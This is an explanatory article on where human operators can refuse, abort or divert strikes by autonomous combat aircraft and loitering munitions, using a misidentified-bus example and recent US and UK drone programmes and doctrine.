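# Human abort options in autonomous combat aircraft

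## What is an autonomous combat aircraft, and what is an abort?

An autonomous combat aircraft is an uncrewed armed aircraft whose software can carry out most of a strike mission, including finding targets and proposing them for attack. A human operator directs or supervises it and can approve or halt its attacks. Some of these aircraft, called collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), fly with crewed fighters and take direction from the fighters' pilots or from an operator on the ground. Air forces are now flight-testing CCA. An abort is the decision to halt an attack that has already begun.

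Suppose one of these aircraft is circling above a road. Its software labels a long vehicle under some trees as a missile launcher. The operator looks at the picture, agrees, and approves an attack. Seconds later the vehicle pulls out into the open, and the operator can see from its row of windows that it is a bus. What happens next depends on whether the missile has left the aircraft, whether it still takes commands in flight, whether the radio link is up, and whether the operator is still watching that screen.

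The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) lists the inadvertent firing of a weapon and firing on an unintended target as separate mishaps. The bus example is the second kind. Nothing broke, and the weapon did what the operator told it to do. The error was a misidentification, meaning that someone or something treated a person or object as a lawful target when it was not.

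### Aircraft, loitering munitions and missiles

A pilot on the ground flies a remotely piloted drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, through a satellite or radio link. The operator of an autonomous combat aircraft gives it a task, such as searching a valley for launchers, and software flies the aircraft and does the searching. Both kinds of aircraft carry weapons and return to base afterwards. A loitering munition circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes. An ordinary guided missile also destroys itself, but its user normally picks the target before launch, and the missile homes in on it after a short flight.

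The 2007 safety guide counts a machine as an unmanned system only if it was designed to return or be recoverable, and it excludes missiles, rockets and artillery. Loitering munitions are hard to classify because they search like aircraft but strike like missiles. The distinction affects how a strike can be stopped. An aircraft and the missiles it carries are separate machines, so ordering the aircraft to turn around does not stop a missile it has already launched. A loitering munition is both aircraft and weapon, so the start of its dive is equivalent to launching a missile.

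A machine's type and age do not determine how much it decides for itself. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, could detect and destroy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security analysis. Operators of early versions of the much newer American Switchblade 600 mostly flew it themselves and gave up control only in the final dive. Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved.

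### The steps of an attack

Militaries break an attack into a sequence that they call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For the question of where a person can intervene, it helps to rename two of them and to split "engage" into release and impact:

1. **Find.** A sensor detects something that might be a target.
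2. **Identify** (the doctrine's "fix"). A closer look establishes what the object is and exactly where it is. Planners also estimate how long it will stay exposed to attack.
3. **Track.** Sensors keep the object in view. If they lose it, the crew has to identify it again, and may have to find it again.
4. **Approve** (the doctrine's "target"). Staff choose a weapon, check the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the likely harm to civilians, and obtain permission. This can be the longest step.
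5. **Release.** Someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, the order reaches the operator, and the weapon leaves the aircraft.
6. **Impact.**
7. **Assess.** Sensors look at the result, and commanders decide whether to attack again.

The bus was misidentified at step 2, and the mistake was discovered somewhere between steps 4 and 6. In principle, the second identity check, just before release, should have caught it. But the Air Force notes that an armed remotely piloted aircraft can find and identify a target almost simultaneously, then go through approval and engagement without lengthy coordination. If one operator does all of this from one video feed, the second check may just be another look at the image that misled the operator the first time.

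The person at the screen does not always have the authority to approve a strike. The weapon's operator normally has that authority for planned targets, but a command post elsewhere may have to clear strikes on targets that turn up during the day. The person who sees the bus may therefore not be the person who approved the strike.

A real attack gives some idea of the pace. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone supposedly saw Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48 and that by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. The steps up to the bomber's diversion therefore took 48 minutes, and the rest took at most about 12. (US troops captured Hussein alive eight months later.) Most proposals for autonomy aim to shorten the 48 minutes. According to Air Force doctrine, a shorter decision cycle carries more risk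 because it leaves less time for coordination.

### Consent control, veto control and full autonomy

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that how much can go wrong before a person steps in depends on how dangerous the task is and how much time passes between the start of a failure and the moment a human can correct it. He divides human control into semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous operation. These three types apply to an aircraft about to fire as follows.

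| Type of control | What the aircraft does | If the operator does nothing | Common name | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent control | Waits for a person to approve before firing | No attack | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Veto control | Fires unless a person objects in time | Attack goes ahead | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Full autonomy | Fires, and no person can step in soon enough | Attack goes ahead | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

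The boundary between veto control and full autonomy is less sharp than it appears in the table. Scharre points out that a supervisor needs time to notice a problem and decide what to do, and that the communications link may add its own delay. If these delays add up to more than the time left before the shot, the supervisor cannot veto it in time. His example of full autonomy is a household thermostat while its owner is away, though the same thermostat is supervised again once the owner returns.

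The last column follows the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for Congress, though the match is only approximate. The official definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which also sets design and review duties. Under that directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes operator-supervised weapons, so in US terms an aircraft under veto control counts as an autonomous weapon even if someone watches it the whole time.

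A semi-autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, should engage only targets that an operator has selected. The software may still find and rank possible targets, steer the weapon and choose when to fire. The operator may also select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original selection still covers each tank that the drones now hunt individually.

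So the US category depends on who chose the target, not on whether the operator can still change that choice. A weapon can have a human "in the loop" and still be impossible to recall. Fire-and-forget missiles, which home in without further help, count as semi-autonomous under the directive if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Operators also picked the targets for the quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025, but each drone carried enough software to continue its attack and detonate after it lost its radio signal.

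The loop phrases have caused a good deal of confusion. Before the directive's 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that "human in the loop" never appears in Defense Department policy. The revised directive does not use the phrase either.

The definitions may soon change. On 8 June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the US president had told the military to adopt AI faster. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, but no revised text had become public by early December 2026.

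### One aircraft, several categories

Because the categories depend on the operator's role, the same aircraft can move between them without a hardware change. Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drones with an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security the drone can run the whole mission cycle alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has found a possible target, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort. Users therefore reportedly run the Altius under consent control, although it is capable of working under veto control.

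Williams and Scharre treat autonomy in much this way in the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, as a capability that sits within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control. The directive partly allows for this view too. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the extra senior review for autonomous weapons only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. An aircraft with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes therefore normally needs that review, whichever mode its crews usually use.

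It is very hard, though, for an outsider to tell which setting was on. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says precision strikes with the Kargu-2 are a human operator's job. The drone's technical abilities are compatible with both accounts.

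### Refusing, aborting and calling off

People use "abort" loosely. The 2007 safety guide defines it as the premature termination of any function, procedure or mission, and Air Force doctrine uses it for an aircraft that turns back with a mechanical fault. For a strike, it helps to distinguish three acts.

*Refusing approval* means that the attack never starts. The operator looks at the supposed launcher, has doubts, and does not consent. This is possible only under consent control. Under veto control, the aircraft is already proceeding by the time the operator can object, so even the earliest objection is an abort.

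*Aborting before release* means stopping an attack that is under way while the weapon is still on the aircraft. Withholding the final command is not enough, because the crew or the software may already have armed the weapon and removed some of its safeguards. The safety guide treats reversing these steps as part of the abort. Its design rule is that an authorised person must be able to abort and return the system to a safe state, "if possible".

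*Calling off a released weapon*, or post-launch abort, means making a guided weapon miss on purpose. Crews call steering it somewhere else a "shift cold." This works only if the weapon can still receive commands or follow a moving aim point, and many cannot.

Confusing the last two could kill people, and ordinary military language can add to the confusion. In the definition that the safety guide reproduces for air defence units, "cease fire" stops only new shots, and missiles already in flight continue to intercept, even though the phrase sounds like an order to stop everything. An operator who sees the bus after the weapon is released cannot save it by stopping further firing.

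### What "fail-safe" means

Engineers use "fail-safe" in a narrower sense than most people do. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, defines it as "capable of preserving safety in the case of failure". The ISO software-quality wording in arc42's *fail safe* specifies that the product does this automatically. A system's fail-safe default is the harmless state it enters by itself when a part fails or no command arrives. Fail-operational design takes the opposite approach and keeps the system working despite the fault. A combat aircraft needs flight controls that keep working after a fault and a weapon release circuit that shuts off.

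According to the Electropedia entry, what counts as safe should be decided separately for each application. In the 2007 guide's example, "weapons armed" is not a safe state while crews are moving and preparing the aircraft, but it is safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack.

Scharre calls the human in the loop a "natural fail-safe", because the operator can halt a malfunctioning weapon before it does more damage. The metaphor is reasonable, but a person is not fail-safe in the engineering sense of returning automatically to a harmless state after a failure. A tired or misled operator can wrongly approve an attack. Consent control is fail-safe when the operator does not respond, because no attack follows if the operator faints or the link drops before approval. Under veto control, the attack proceeds if the operator does not respond, unless the designers add a rule that a lost link cancels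 it.

Neither arrangement would have helped the bus, because the link was up, the approval was genuine and every circuit worked, so the aircraft had no fault or lost signal to react to. Someone has to recognise the bus and order the stop. The decision window is the time available to do this, from when the operator can first see the bus's windows to the last moment at which a stop command still works.

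## Where can a person stop a strike before the weapon is released?

A person can stop a strike at roughly five points before the aircraft releases the weapon. Before take-off, planners can rule the strike out by limiting where, when and at what the aircraft may shoot. Later, someone can decline to arm the weapon, reject the target identification, refuse to approve the shot or, finally, cancel the attack after approving it. Air forces divide these jobs differently and sometimes give several of them to one person, so this list is only a rough guide.

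| Stop option | Who usually holds it | What that person needs to know | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and target type | Planners and the commander who signs the plan | Who and what will be in the area during the flight | Take-off, unless the aircraft accepts new limits in the air |
| Arming | The operator, or software following a plan | Whether the aircraft is in the right place and on the right task | The arming command |
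| Confirmation of identity | The operator, sometimes with analysts | What the object really is | Approval to fire |
| Approval to fire | The operator, or a command post with the authority | Identity, rules of engagement, likely harm to civilians | A yes under consent control, or the end of the objection period under veto control |
| Cancellation | Whoever has a working command link to the aircraft | That something is wrong with an attack already under way | The weapon leaving the aircraft |

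### Limits set in planning

Planners can draw a boundary on the map, set the hours during which the aircraft may attack, and list the kinds of target it may propose. The aircraft carries these limits on board, so they still apply if the operator is distracted or the radio link fails. But they are only as current as the plan. If a bus company reroutes its service through a valley inside the boundary after take-off, the software will still allow attacks there.

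Limits on area and time protect against misidentification much better than limits on target type. The software needs only positions to stay within a boundary and only a clock to stay within a time limit, but it needs a correct identification to follow a limit on target type. An order to attack only missile launchers would not have protected the bus, because the software had labelled the bus a launcher.

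Robert Merryweather, technology director of the British manufacturer BAE Systems, describes a separate layer of software with fixed rules in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026). Before the aircraft carries out any proposed action, the layer checks it against the rules of engagement, human authorisation, safety policies and geofences, which are boundaries written into software. The layer is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same answer. That works well for enforcing a geofence or checking that an authorisation has arrived. It works less well for rules of engagement, because the input includes what the target is, and a wrongly labelled target could pass the check. Merryweather illustrates the idea with an imagined mission and does not name an aircraft that uses it.

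### Arming

Arming removes the safeguards that keep a weapon from firing by accident. In a crewed fighter, the pilot does this with a master arm switch. On an uncrewed aircraft, the operator could send an arming command, or the software could arm the weapon automatically at a set point in the mission.

If only a person can arm the weapon, that person can prevent a mistaken shot without noticing the mistake, by waiting to arm it until an attack is likely. If the software arms the weapon as part of its firing routine, there is no separate human decision to arm it. It is hard to tell which arrangement the American aircraft use. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, which announced the first CCA missile firing, states who decides on release but does not mention arming.

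### Confirming the identity

An operator can reject a false identification only if they see evidence that it is false, and the software often controls what they see. In *The RAF Drones That Could Kill Without Human Approval*, the journalist Kate Wathall, who spoke to a member of the team developing BAE's Taranis drone, reports that operators could tell Taranis to look for people, tanks or buildings. The software would then pass on only the findings it rated as relevant. This saves the operator a lot of watching, but evidence that a target is a bus, such as a few frames showing its row of windows, might never reach the ground.

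In air combat, the operator may have no picture of the target. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes a manager at the American company Anduril on the July 2026 firing. According to the manager, the company's software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired. A track is a running record of an object's position, speed and heading, and all three can be accurate even when the track is mislabelled. Air-to-air combat is to be the main mission of the first American CCAs, so operators may often have to judge targets by their tracks.

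The target was digital, so there was no real aircraft to misidentify. The firing showed that an order to attack produced a launch, but not whether the operator would have caught a wrong target.

### What silence means

If the operator does not respond, the shot is prevented under consent control and permitted under veto control. An operator can have good reasons not to respond yet, such as waiting for a clearer view or asking a command post for permission. Under consent control, an operator who suspects that the launcher is a bus can take ten more seconds to look, but under veto control the operator has to object before taking that time.

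During those ten seconds of waiting, a real launcher may drive away or an enemy fighter may shoot first. The case for veto control is strongest when the threat is very fast and easy to identify, such as a missile flying at a ship, and weaker when it is a long vehicle parked under trees, which is stationary and hard to identify.

The choice between consent and veto control matters more as one person controls more aircraft. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that ratios of three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter have come up in the past, though it is not clear how many the Air Force now expects one operator to manage. If eight aircraft propose targets at once and the operator has time to examine only one, the other seven wait under consent control but attack targets nobody has checked under veto control.

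But consent control protects only until the operator says yes. From then until release, the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it, just as it does under veto control. The operator in the bus example had said yes a few seconds before seeing the windows, so doing nothing would have killed the passengers.

### Cancelling after approval

The time between approval and weapon release depends on what the operator has approved. If the approval means "fire now", it may be a second or two. If it means "attack that target", the aircraft may first have to fly into range and line up the shot, which could take minutes. A longer interval gives the operator more time to notice an error, but the situation on the ground is also more likely to change.

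The Air Force's statements about Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) leave unclear whether a person must confirm the weapon's release or only order the attack. The service says the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White said the tests had shown that CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The simplest explanation consistent with both statements is that a person orders the attack, and the software then carries out the steps and picks the moment of release within limits set by a pilot. The sequence might also pause for a final confirmation, but the announcement does not describe one.

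To cancel a strike, the operator needs a command that reaches the aircraft and software that will obey it partway through the sequence. Designers have said little in public about this. Merryweather comes closest, with a scheme in which obeying an urgent human command is one of the near-instant responses, alongside avoiding a mid-air collision. He gives no response time or test result. The Air Force says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which implies that a cancel command exists, but it doesn't say how late the command works. Neither Merryweather nor the Air Force says how many last-minute abort options a designer should provide.

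Designers could make the interval between approval and release safer by having each approval expire after a few seconds, or by making the operator hold down a switch until the weapon leaves. If the operator stopped giving input at any point before release, the weapon would not fire. But a brief radio dropout would also cancel attacks the operator still wanted.

### Taranis

BAE's Taranis, a stealthy experimental jet about the size of a Hawk trainer, is a useful historical example because the company set out, step by step, what the aircraft and people would each do. The government and industry paid £185 million for it, and it first flew on 10 August 2013, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. The ministry said the jet's purpose was to show that Britain could build an uncrewed aircraft able to carry out strikes "under the control of a human operator".

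BAE Systems' fact sheet *Taranis*, written before the aircraft flew, describes the planned trial. Taranis would follow a programmed route to a search area and relay intelligence to mission command on the ground. When the aircraft identified a target, mission command would verify it and authorize a simulated firing. The aircraft would then carry out the simulated firing and fly home along the programmed route.

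This is consent control, with the corridor as a planning limit. The fact sheet makes the mission commander responsible for both verifying the target and authorising release. That makes responsibility clear, but a commander who wrongly verified the bus as a launcher would probably also approve the attack. BAE did not describe a way to cancel after authorisation, though one was less necessary in a trial without real weapons. It is also unclear how much of the plan BAE carried out. The ministry's account of the 2013 flights covers take-off, landing, altitudes and speeds, but does not mention a simulated attack.

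The human checks in Taranis were a matter of policy more than of technical necessity. Wathall reported that the drone had a series of checkpoints at which a person had to give the go-ahead, and that it could operate without them if the law changed. British rules of engagement in 2016 required a human to authorise each target individually, but BAE executives told journalists that year that "the rules of engagement could change". The campaign group Drone Wars UK relayed the remark from press reports in its article *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting*, and cited a report in The Times that BAE was proceeding on the basis that customers might one day require an autonomous strike capability. The British government responded by repeating that its policy was not to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

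BAE did not announce an aircraft that would fire without permission, and companies often design for requirements that may never arise. But if a checkpoint exists only in software, a later government could remove it without building a new aircraft, and someone watching the aircraft fly would see no difference.

### American CCA in late 2026

The US Air Force has ordered two CCA designs into production, Anduril's Fury (tested as the YFQ-44A) and General Atomics' Vengeance (tested as the YFQ-42A). It wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032.

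The Air Force's public position on firing has been consistent for several years. TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say (Updated)* quotes Major General R. Scott Jobe telling reporters in 2022, "I'm not going to have this robot go out and just start shooting things." TWZ understood that a human would remain the final decision maker on lethal force "for the foreseeable future", which leaves the end date unstated. The July 2026 announcement states without that qualifier that CCA will not employ weapons autonomously, which is consent control if taken literally.

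The tests in 2026 tried out different parts of this arrangement:

- **February:** The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reported that the pilot of an F-22 fighter had directed an MQ-20, another General Atomics drone, through manoeuvres, patrols and simulated attacks.
- **July:** A YFQ-44A became the first American CCA to fire a missile. It was an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026).
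- **October:** An F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time, as D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reported. The pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a single aircraft, and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.
- **November:** A YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, places the test over the China Lake range in California.

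In October a fighter pilot directed a CCA that fired nothing, while the July and November aircraft fired missiles on the orders of operators whom the Air Force did not identify. The July operator was probably on the ground, since no F-22 had yet controlled one of these aircraft in flight. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes the Air Force as saying that earlier flights with inert weapons had checked that the aircraft carried out operator commands precisely. In the quoted statement, the Air Force does not specify whether "cancel" was one of those commands.

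Foreign tests have gone further by using physical targets. In December 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma drone fired a missile at a target drone, and later that month an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully engaged one with an AIM-120. These firings show that the missiles and aircraft work together, but they provide little evidence about whether an operator would refuse a bad shot, because everyone at a test range knows what the target is before the aircraft takes off.

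A more realistic trial of how pilots work with CCA may now be under way. On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that several of the aircraft had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that flight trackers showed two of each type landing at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force declined to give further details of the journey, citing operational security, and no results were public by 5 December.

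In these announcements, the Air Force says that a human approves every weapon release, but not which human. It might be the F-22 pilot, an operator on the ground or a commander elsewhere, and it might vary by mission. The Air Force also does not say whether a second person has to agree, or whether anyone other than the approving operator can cancel. The phrase "high-level tactical directives" is unclear too. It could cover an order to attack one particular aircraft, which leaves the software little choice of target, or an order to clear an area of airspace, which could leave it a lot. Under the stated policy, an order to clear an area should not be enough to release a weapon without further approval.

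### Brontanax

Britain's equivalent is at an earlier stage. BAE unveiled Brontanax, a self-funded prototype CCA, at the Farnborough air show on 22 July 2026, and the Royal Air Force plans to fly it in 2027. Jennings (2026) reported in *Farnborough 2026* that the prototype will inform Storm Fighter, a programme to produce an operational aircraft around the turn of the decade.

BAE's press release, reproduced in Naval News' *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax*, says that a Typhoon pilot or a mission commander will operate the aircraft "from range". It does not say who will verify targets or authorise weapon release. TWZ's *Brontanax Fighter Drone Is The UK’s Big Leap Into Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) noted that BAE also gave no details of how far Brontanax can carry out missions without human control. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *BAE Bets on Sovereignty, Unveils Brontanax Loyal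 Wingman to British Military*, BAE describes the software as having "goal-based autonomy". That usually means the operator sets an objective and the software works out how to reach it.

BAE disclosed more about Taranis, whose fact sheet named the mission commander as the person who would do both jobs. Brontanax has two possible operators, so BAE and the air force will have to decide what happens when control passes from one to the other. If the pilot approves an attack and then hands the aircraft to the ground, the mission commander must be able to cancel the attack and have enough information to know when to do so. Otherwise the handover could remove a chance to stop the strike. BAE may well have worked this out already, but it has not published the arrangement.

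### Altius

Anduril's Altius could act alone, but it reportedly waits for an operator to choose between engaging and aborting. A person's chance to stop a strike can therefore depend on a rule about when the aircraft requires a person's decision.

An operator with those two choices may also make neither. If the drone then keeps circling until the operator answers, it is under consent control. If it attacks when a countdown runs out, it is under veto control, even though the screen might show the same two buttons. The chief executive's statement that the operator must decide suggests consent control, but it is the manufacturer's description of normal use and does not prove that the software enforces the rule in every mode.

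The armed versions of the Altius are loitering munitions, which attack by diving into their targets, so the last chance to stop a strike before release ends when the dive begins. If the operator then sees that the target is, for example, a bus full of passengers, they can stop the strike only if the drone still accepts an order to turn away.

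## Can a weapon be called off after release?

Crews can call off some guided weapons after release if they act early in the flight, which often lasts less than 30 seconds. The Congressional Research Service describes a guided munition as one that can change its path in flight to correct for targeting errors, weather and other problems. But some guided weapons cannot accept a new destination after release. A bomb that steers itself to map coordinates, for example, will continue toward them regardless of what the crew learns after dropping it.

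### Moving the laser spot

Discussion of post-launch abort usually centres on the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile of about 100 pounds that arms the Reaper drone. If the missile in the bus example were a Hellfire, an abort would go like this:

1. Before launch, the commander approves a second impact point, such as an empty field, and the circumstances in which the crew may use it. The crew reads these instructions back.
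2. The sensor operator, who works the drone's camera and laser, holds the laser on the target. The laser pulses in a set code.
3. The pilot fires. A seeker in the missile's nose detects the coded pulses reflecting off the target and steers towards them.
4. Someone sees that the target is a bus and calls the abort.
5. The sensor operator moves the laser spot from the bus to the field.
6. The missile follows the spot and explodes in the field.

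According to Thompson, in *Cleared hot*, a U.S. Air Force article about Predator and Reaper crews, the order comes from a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes in support of ground troops. The sensor operator, who controls the laser, then carries it out. If an analyst elsewhere notices the bus first, the warning may have to pass through the controller before it reaches the sensor operator.

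A crew cannot safely call off a laser-guided Hellfire by switching off the laser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the shared doctrine of the US services for these strikes, warns that if the laser does not stay on the target long enough, the seeker can lose its lock and the weapon's flight becomes unpredictable. The crew therefore has to keep guiding the missile until it explodes somewhere harmless.

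Steering a laser-guided weapon away from its target can be slightly easier when the target is moving. A bus travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so if the sensor operator stops following it, the laser spot is about 40 metres behind the bus after three seconds. On a busy road, though, the laser may then be pointing at another vehicle.

Mike Schmitt and Matthew King reported in Just Security in 2018 that the United States and its partners had used the shift cold in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and that the Israeli Air Force also used it. They were mainly discussing strikes on a correctly identified enemy in which civilians come into view after launch. The technique works the same way when the target itself is wrong, but someone then has to reverse a judgement they made moments earlier, which may take longer than noticing a civilian.

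### How late is too late?

The distance a weapon can shift depends on how hard it can turn and, even more, on how much time it has left. In the simplest case, a weapon that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* for *t* seconds moves sideways by ½*at*², so halving the time cuts the distance to a quarter. The table uses two illustrative accelerations, 1 g (the acceleration of a falling object) and 0.25 g.

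| Time left when the weapon starts to turn | Shift at 1 g | Shift at ¼ g |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 490 m | 120 m |
| 5 seconds | 120 m | 30 m |
| 3 seconds | 44 m | 11 m |
| 1 second | 5 m | 1 m |

These figures do not describe any actual weapon. A real weapon with the same turning ability would do somewhat worse, because it takes time to start the turn and has to keep the laser spot within its seeker's view.

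The distance a weapon must be diverted depends on its warhead. In an article in The Conversation, a researcher who watched British Reaper crews at work estimated the Hellfire's blast radius at several metres, based on a UK Ministry of Defence video. A 2,000-pound bomb can kill people several hundred metres away. By the table's figures, a Hellfire with three seconds left might miss the bus by enough. A 2,000-pound bomb that had to move 300 metres would need about 8 seconds at 1 g, or 16 seconds at a quarter of that. That time would start only after someone had recognised the bus and given the order.

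Bombs are also less agile than missiles, since they have no motor and steer with fins as they fall. This may explain why sources disagree about which weapons are suitable for diverting. Schmitt and King include the Paveway II and the GBU-54, both laser-guided bombs, among the weapons that crews can in principle divert. In a 2014 publication, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the Hellfire as capable of being diverted but recommend against trying to divert either bomb. They have since revised the publication, so the current list may differ.

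Schmitt and King give flight times from under 30 seconds to over a minute, depending on the weapon, the height of release and the distance to the target. They point out that a longer flight gives civilians more time to wander into the area but also gives the crew more time to react. For a misidentified target, only the second effect matters much, because the passengers were in danger from the moment of release and each extra second gives the crew another chance to see the windows. However, a longer flight usually means firing from farther away, where the picture may be worse.

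The crew also needs live video sharp enough to show who is at the target. Cloud can block the video and stop the crew from steering the weapon at the same time, because even light cloud can disrupt the laser beam. Distance also adds a communications delay, which the Joint Chiefs rate as significant for unmanned aircraft but not for crewed aircraft or controllers on the ground.

### Finding somewhere else to hit

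A diverted missile still explodes, so the crew needs a safer place to put it. Staff may have time to look for one before a planned attack, but when a target turns up during the day, they often know much less about who is nearby. In a town, there may be no empty ground within reach. The Joint Chiefs require the commander to consider the area between the target and the alternative point as well, presumably because a missile diverted late could land there. They warn that moving the impact point can significantly increase the risk to civilians and friendly troops.

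Lawyers disagree about how to classify the diversion of a missile in flight. International law forbids attacks on civilian objects, and even an empty car park is a civilian object. Schmitt and King argue that diverting the missile continues the original attack and is therefore not a new attack on the car park. Adil Haque replies in *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic*, published by Just Security, that this would excuse too much. A crew could learn while the missile was in flight that a beloved cultural leader was within range, redirect the missile at that person, and still call it the same attack. Haque prefers to treat a diversion made only to spare civilians as ending the attack, and says the crew must end it in whatever way does least harm.

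Both accounts allow the crew to aim for the car park. But the choice is still hard if there are people at both points, and the crew may have only a few seconds to compare them. A designer could have the software do part of that work before launch, by storing an alternative point and checking it with the camera shortly before release. This would help more with a field that has stayed empty all morning than with a road or a market, where the check could be out of date by the time the missile arrived.

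### Weapons that fly to stored coordinates

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. The crew or the aircraft loads the target's coordinates before release, and the bomb then steers itself toward them using satellite positioning and internal sensors that measure its motion. It works through cloud and needs no laser. The basic kit has no camera that could show the crew civilians and no radio that could receive a new aim point from them.

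In an example mission in the Joint Chiefs' publication, the crew of an F/A-18F fighter drops a GBU-38, a 500-pound JDAM, on a mortar team and tells the controller that it will hit in 27 seconds. That would be a fairly long time in which to divert a Hellfire. But if the controller had realised one second after release that the supposed mortar team were farmers, no one could have diverted the bomb in the remaining 26 seconds, only tried to warn the people below.

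With a data link, the crew can send new coordinates to a radio receiver on the weapon after release. If the link is two-way, the weapon can also transmit its position and confirm that it has received the change. Newer versions of the American Tomahawk cruise missile have a two-way satellite link, so operators can send the missile to a different target during a flight that may last an hour or more. Unlike a Hellfire crew, they have time to check the target again and consult a commander.

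A data link can carry an abort order to a weapon after release, but the link can fail. The weapon also needs software that accepts the order late in flight, a safe place to go, and enough fuel or height to get there. For a long-range missile, the most useful evidence for deciding whether to abort may come from a camera near the target, since the aircraft that launched it could be hundreds of kilometres away.

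Both American CCA designs fired the AIM-120 air-to-air missile in tests in 2026. On a long shot, the missile first flies towards the target's predicted position while the launching aircraft sends it updates, then switches on its own radar for the final approach. Cutting off the updates is not a reliable way to abort, because the missile can continue to the last predicted position, turn on its radar there and home in on whatever it finds, which in crowded airspace might be an airliner. The latest version has a two-way data link, but it is unclear whether an operator can use it to order a deliberate miss. The Air Force has not reported trying to call off the missile in either test.

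### A last resort

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe post-launch abort as a last resort for rare cases. They write that it is very difficult to do properly, adds uncertainty and risk, and must begin very early in the weapon's flight. They also tell planners that it "should not be briefed as a viable option to decision makers" for reducing collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property.

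There is a good reason for this instruction beyond the technical difficulty. A commander who is unsure about a long vehicle under some trees might refuse the strike or wait for a better picture. But if staff say the crew can still divert the missile, the commander may see approving the strike and watching what happens as a reasonable compromise. That would postpone the decision until the crew has the least time and the fewest choices.

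Before release, anyone involved can call an abort whenever they think it necessary. After release, the crew may divert the weapon only if the commander has authorised it beforehand and the controller has explicitly told the crew that the plan is approved. Telling the crew where the alternative point is does not count as permission to use it, and in the publication's words, "silence is not consent". If a crew launched without such a plan and then saw the bus, the procedure would not permit them to divert the weapon, although there is also a legal duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out to be civilian.

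The radio call could cause confusion as well. The Joint Chiefs define "abort" as ending an attack before weapons release, but a controller uses the same word, after the aircraft's call sign, to start a post-launch abort. A crew that hears it just as the missile leaves has to work out which action to take. On an autonomous aircraft, the software could choose the action. A single stop button could hold the weapon if it was still on board, or move the laser to the stored alternative point if it had been released. That should be faster than a spoken order passing between two or three people, but it would need thorough testing because a fault could send a missile to the wrong place.

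Designers should not count post-launch abort as a stop option for an aircraft that carries only basic JDAMs. For an aircraft with Hellfires, whether it counts depends on the range, weather and surroundings of each shot. Operators would get a more accurate picture if the aircraft worked this out before each release and showed them the result, such as "can divert for the first 12 seconds" or "cannot divert". The time shown should come from test firings rather than from the weapon's best possible performance.

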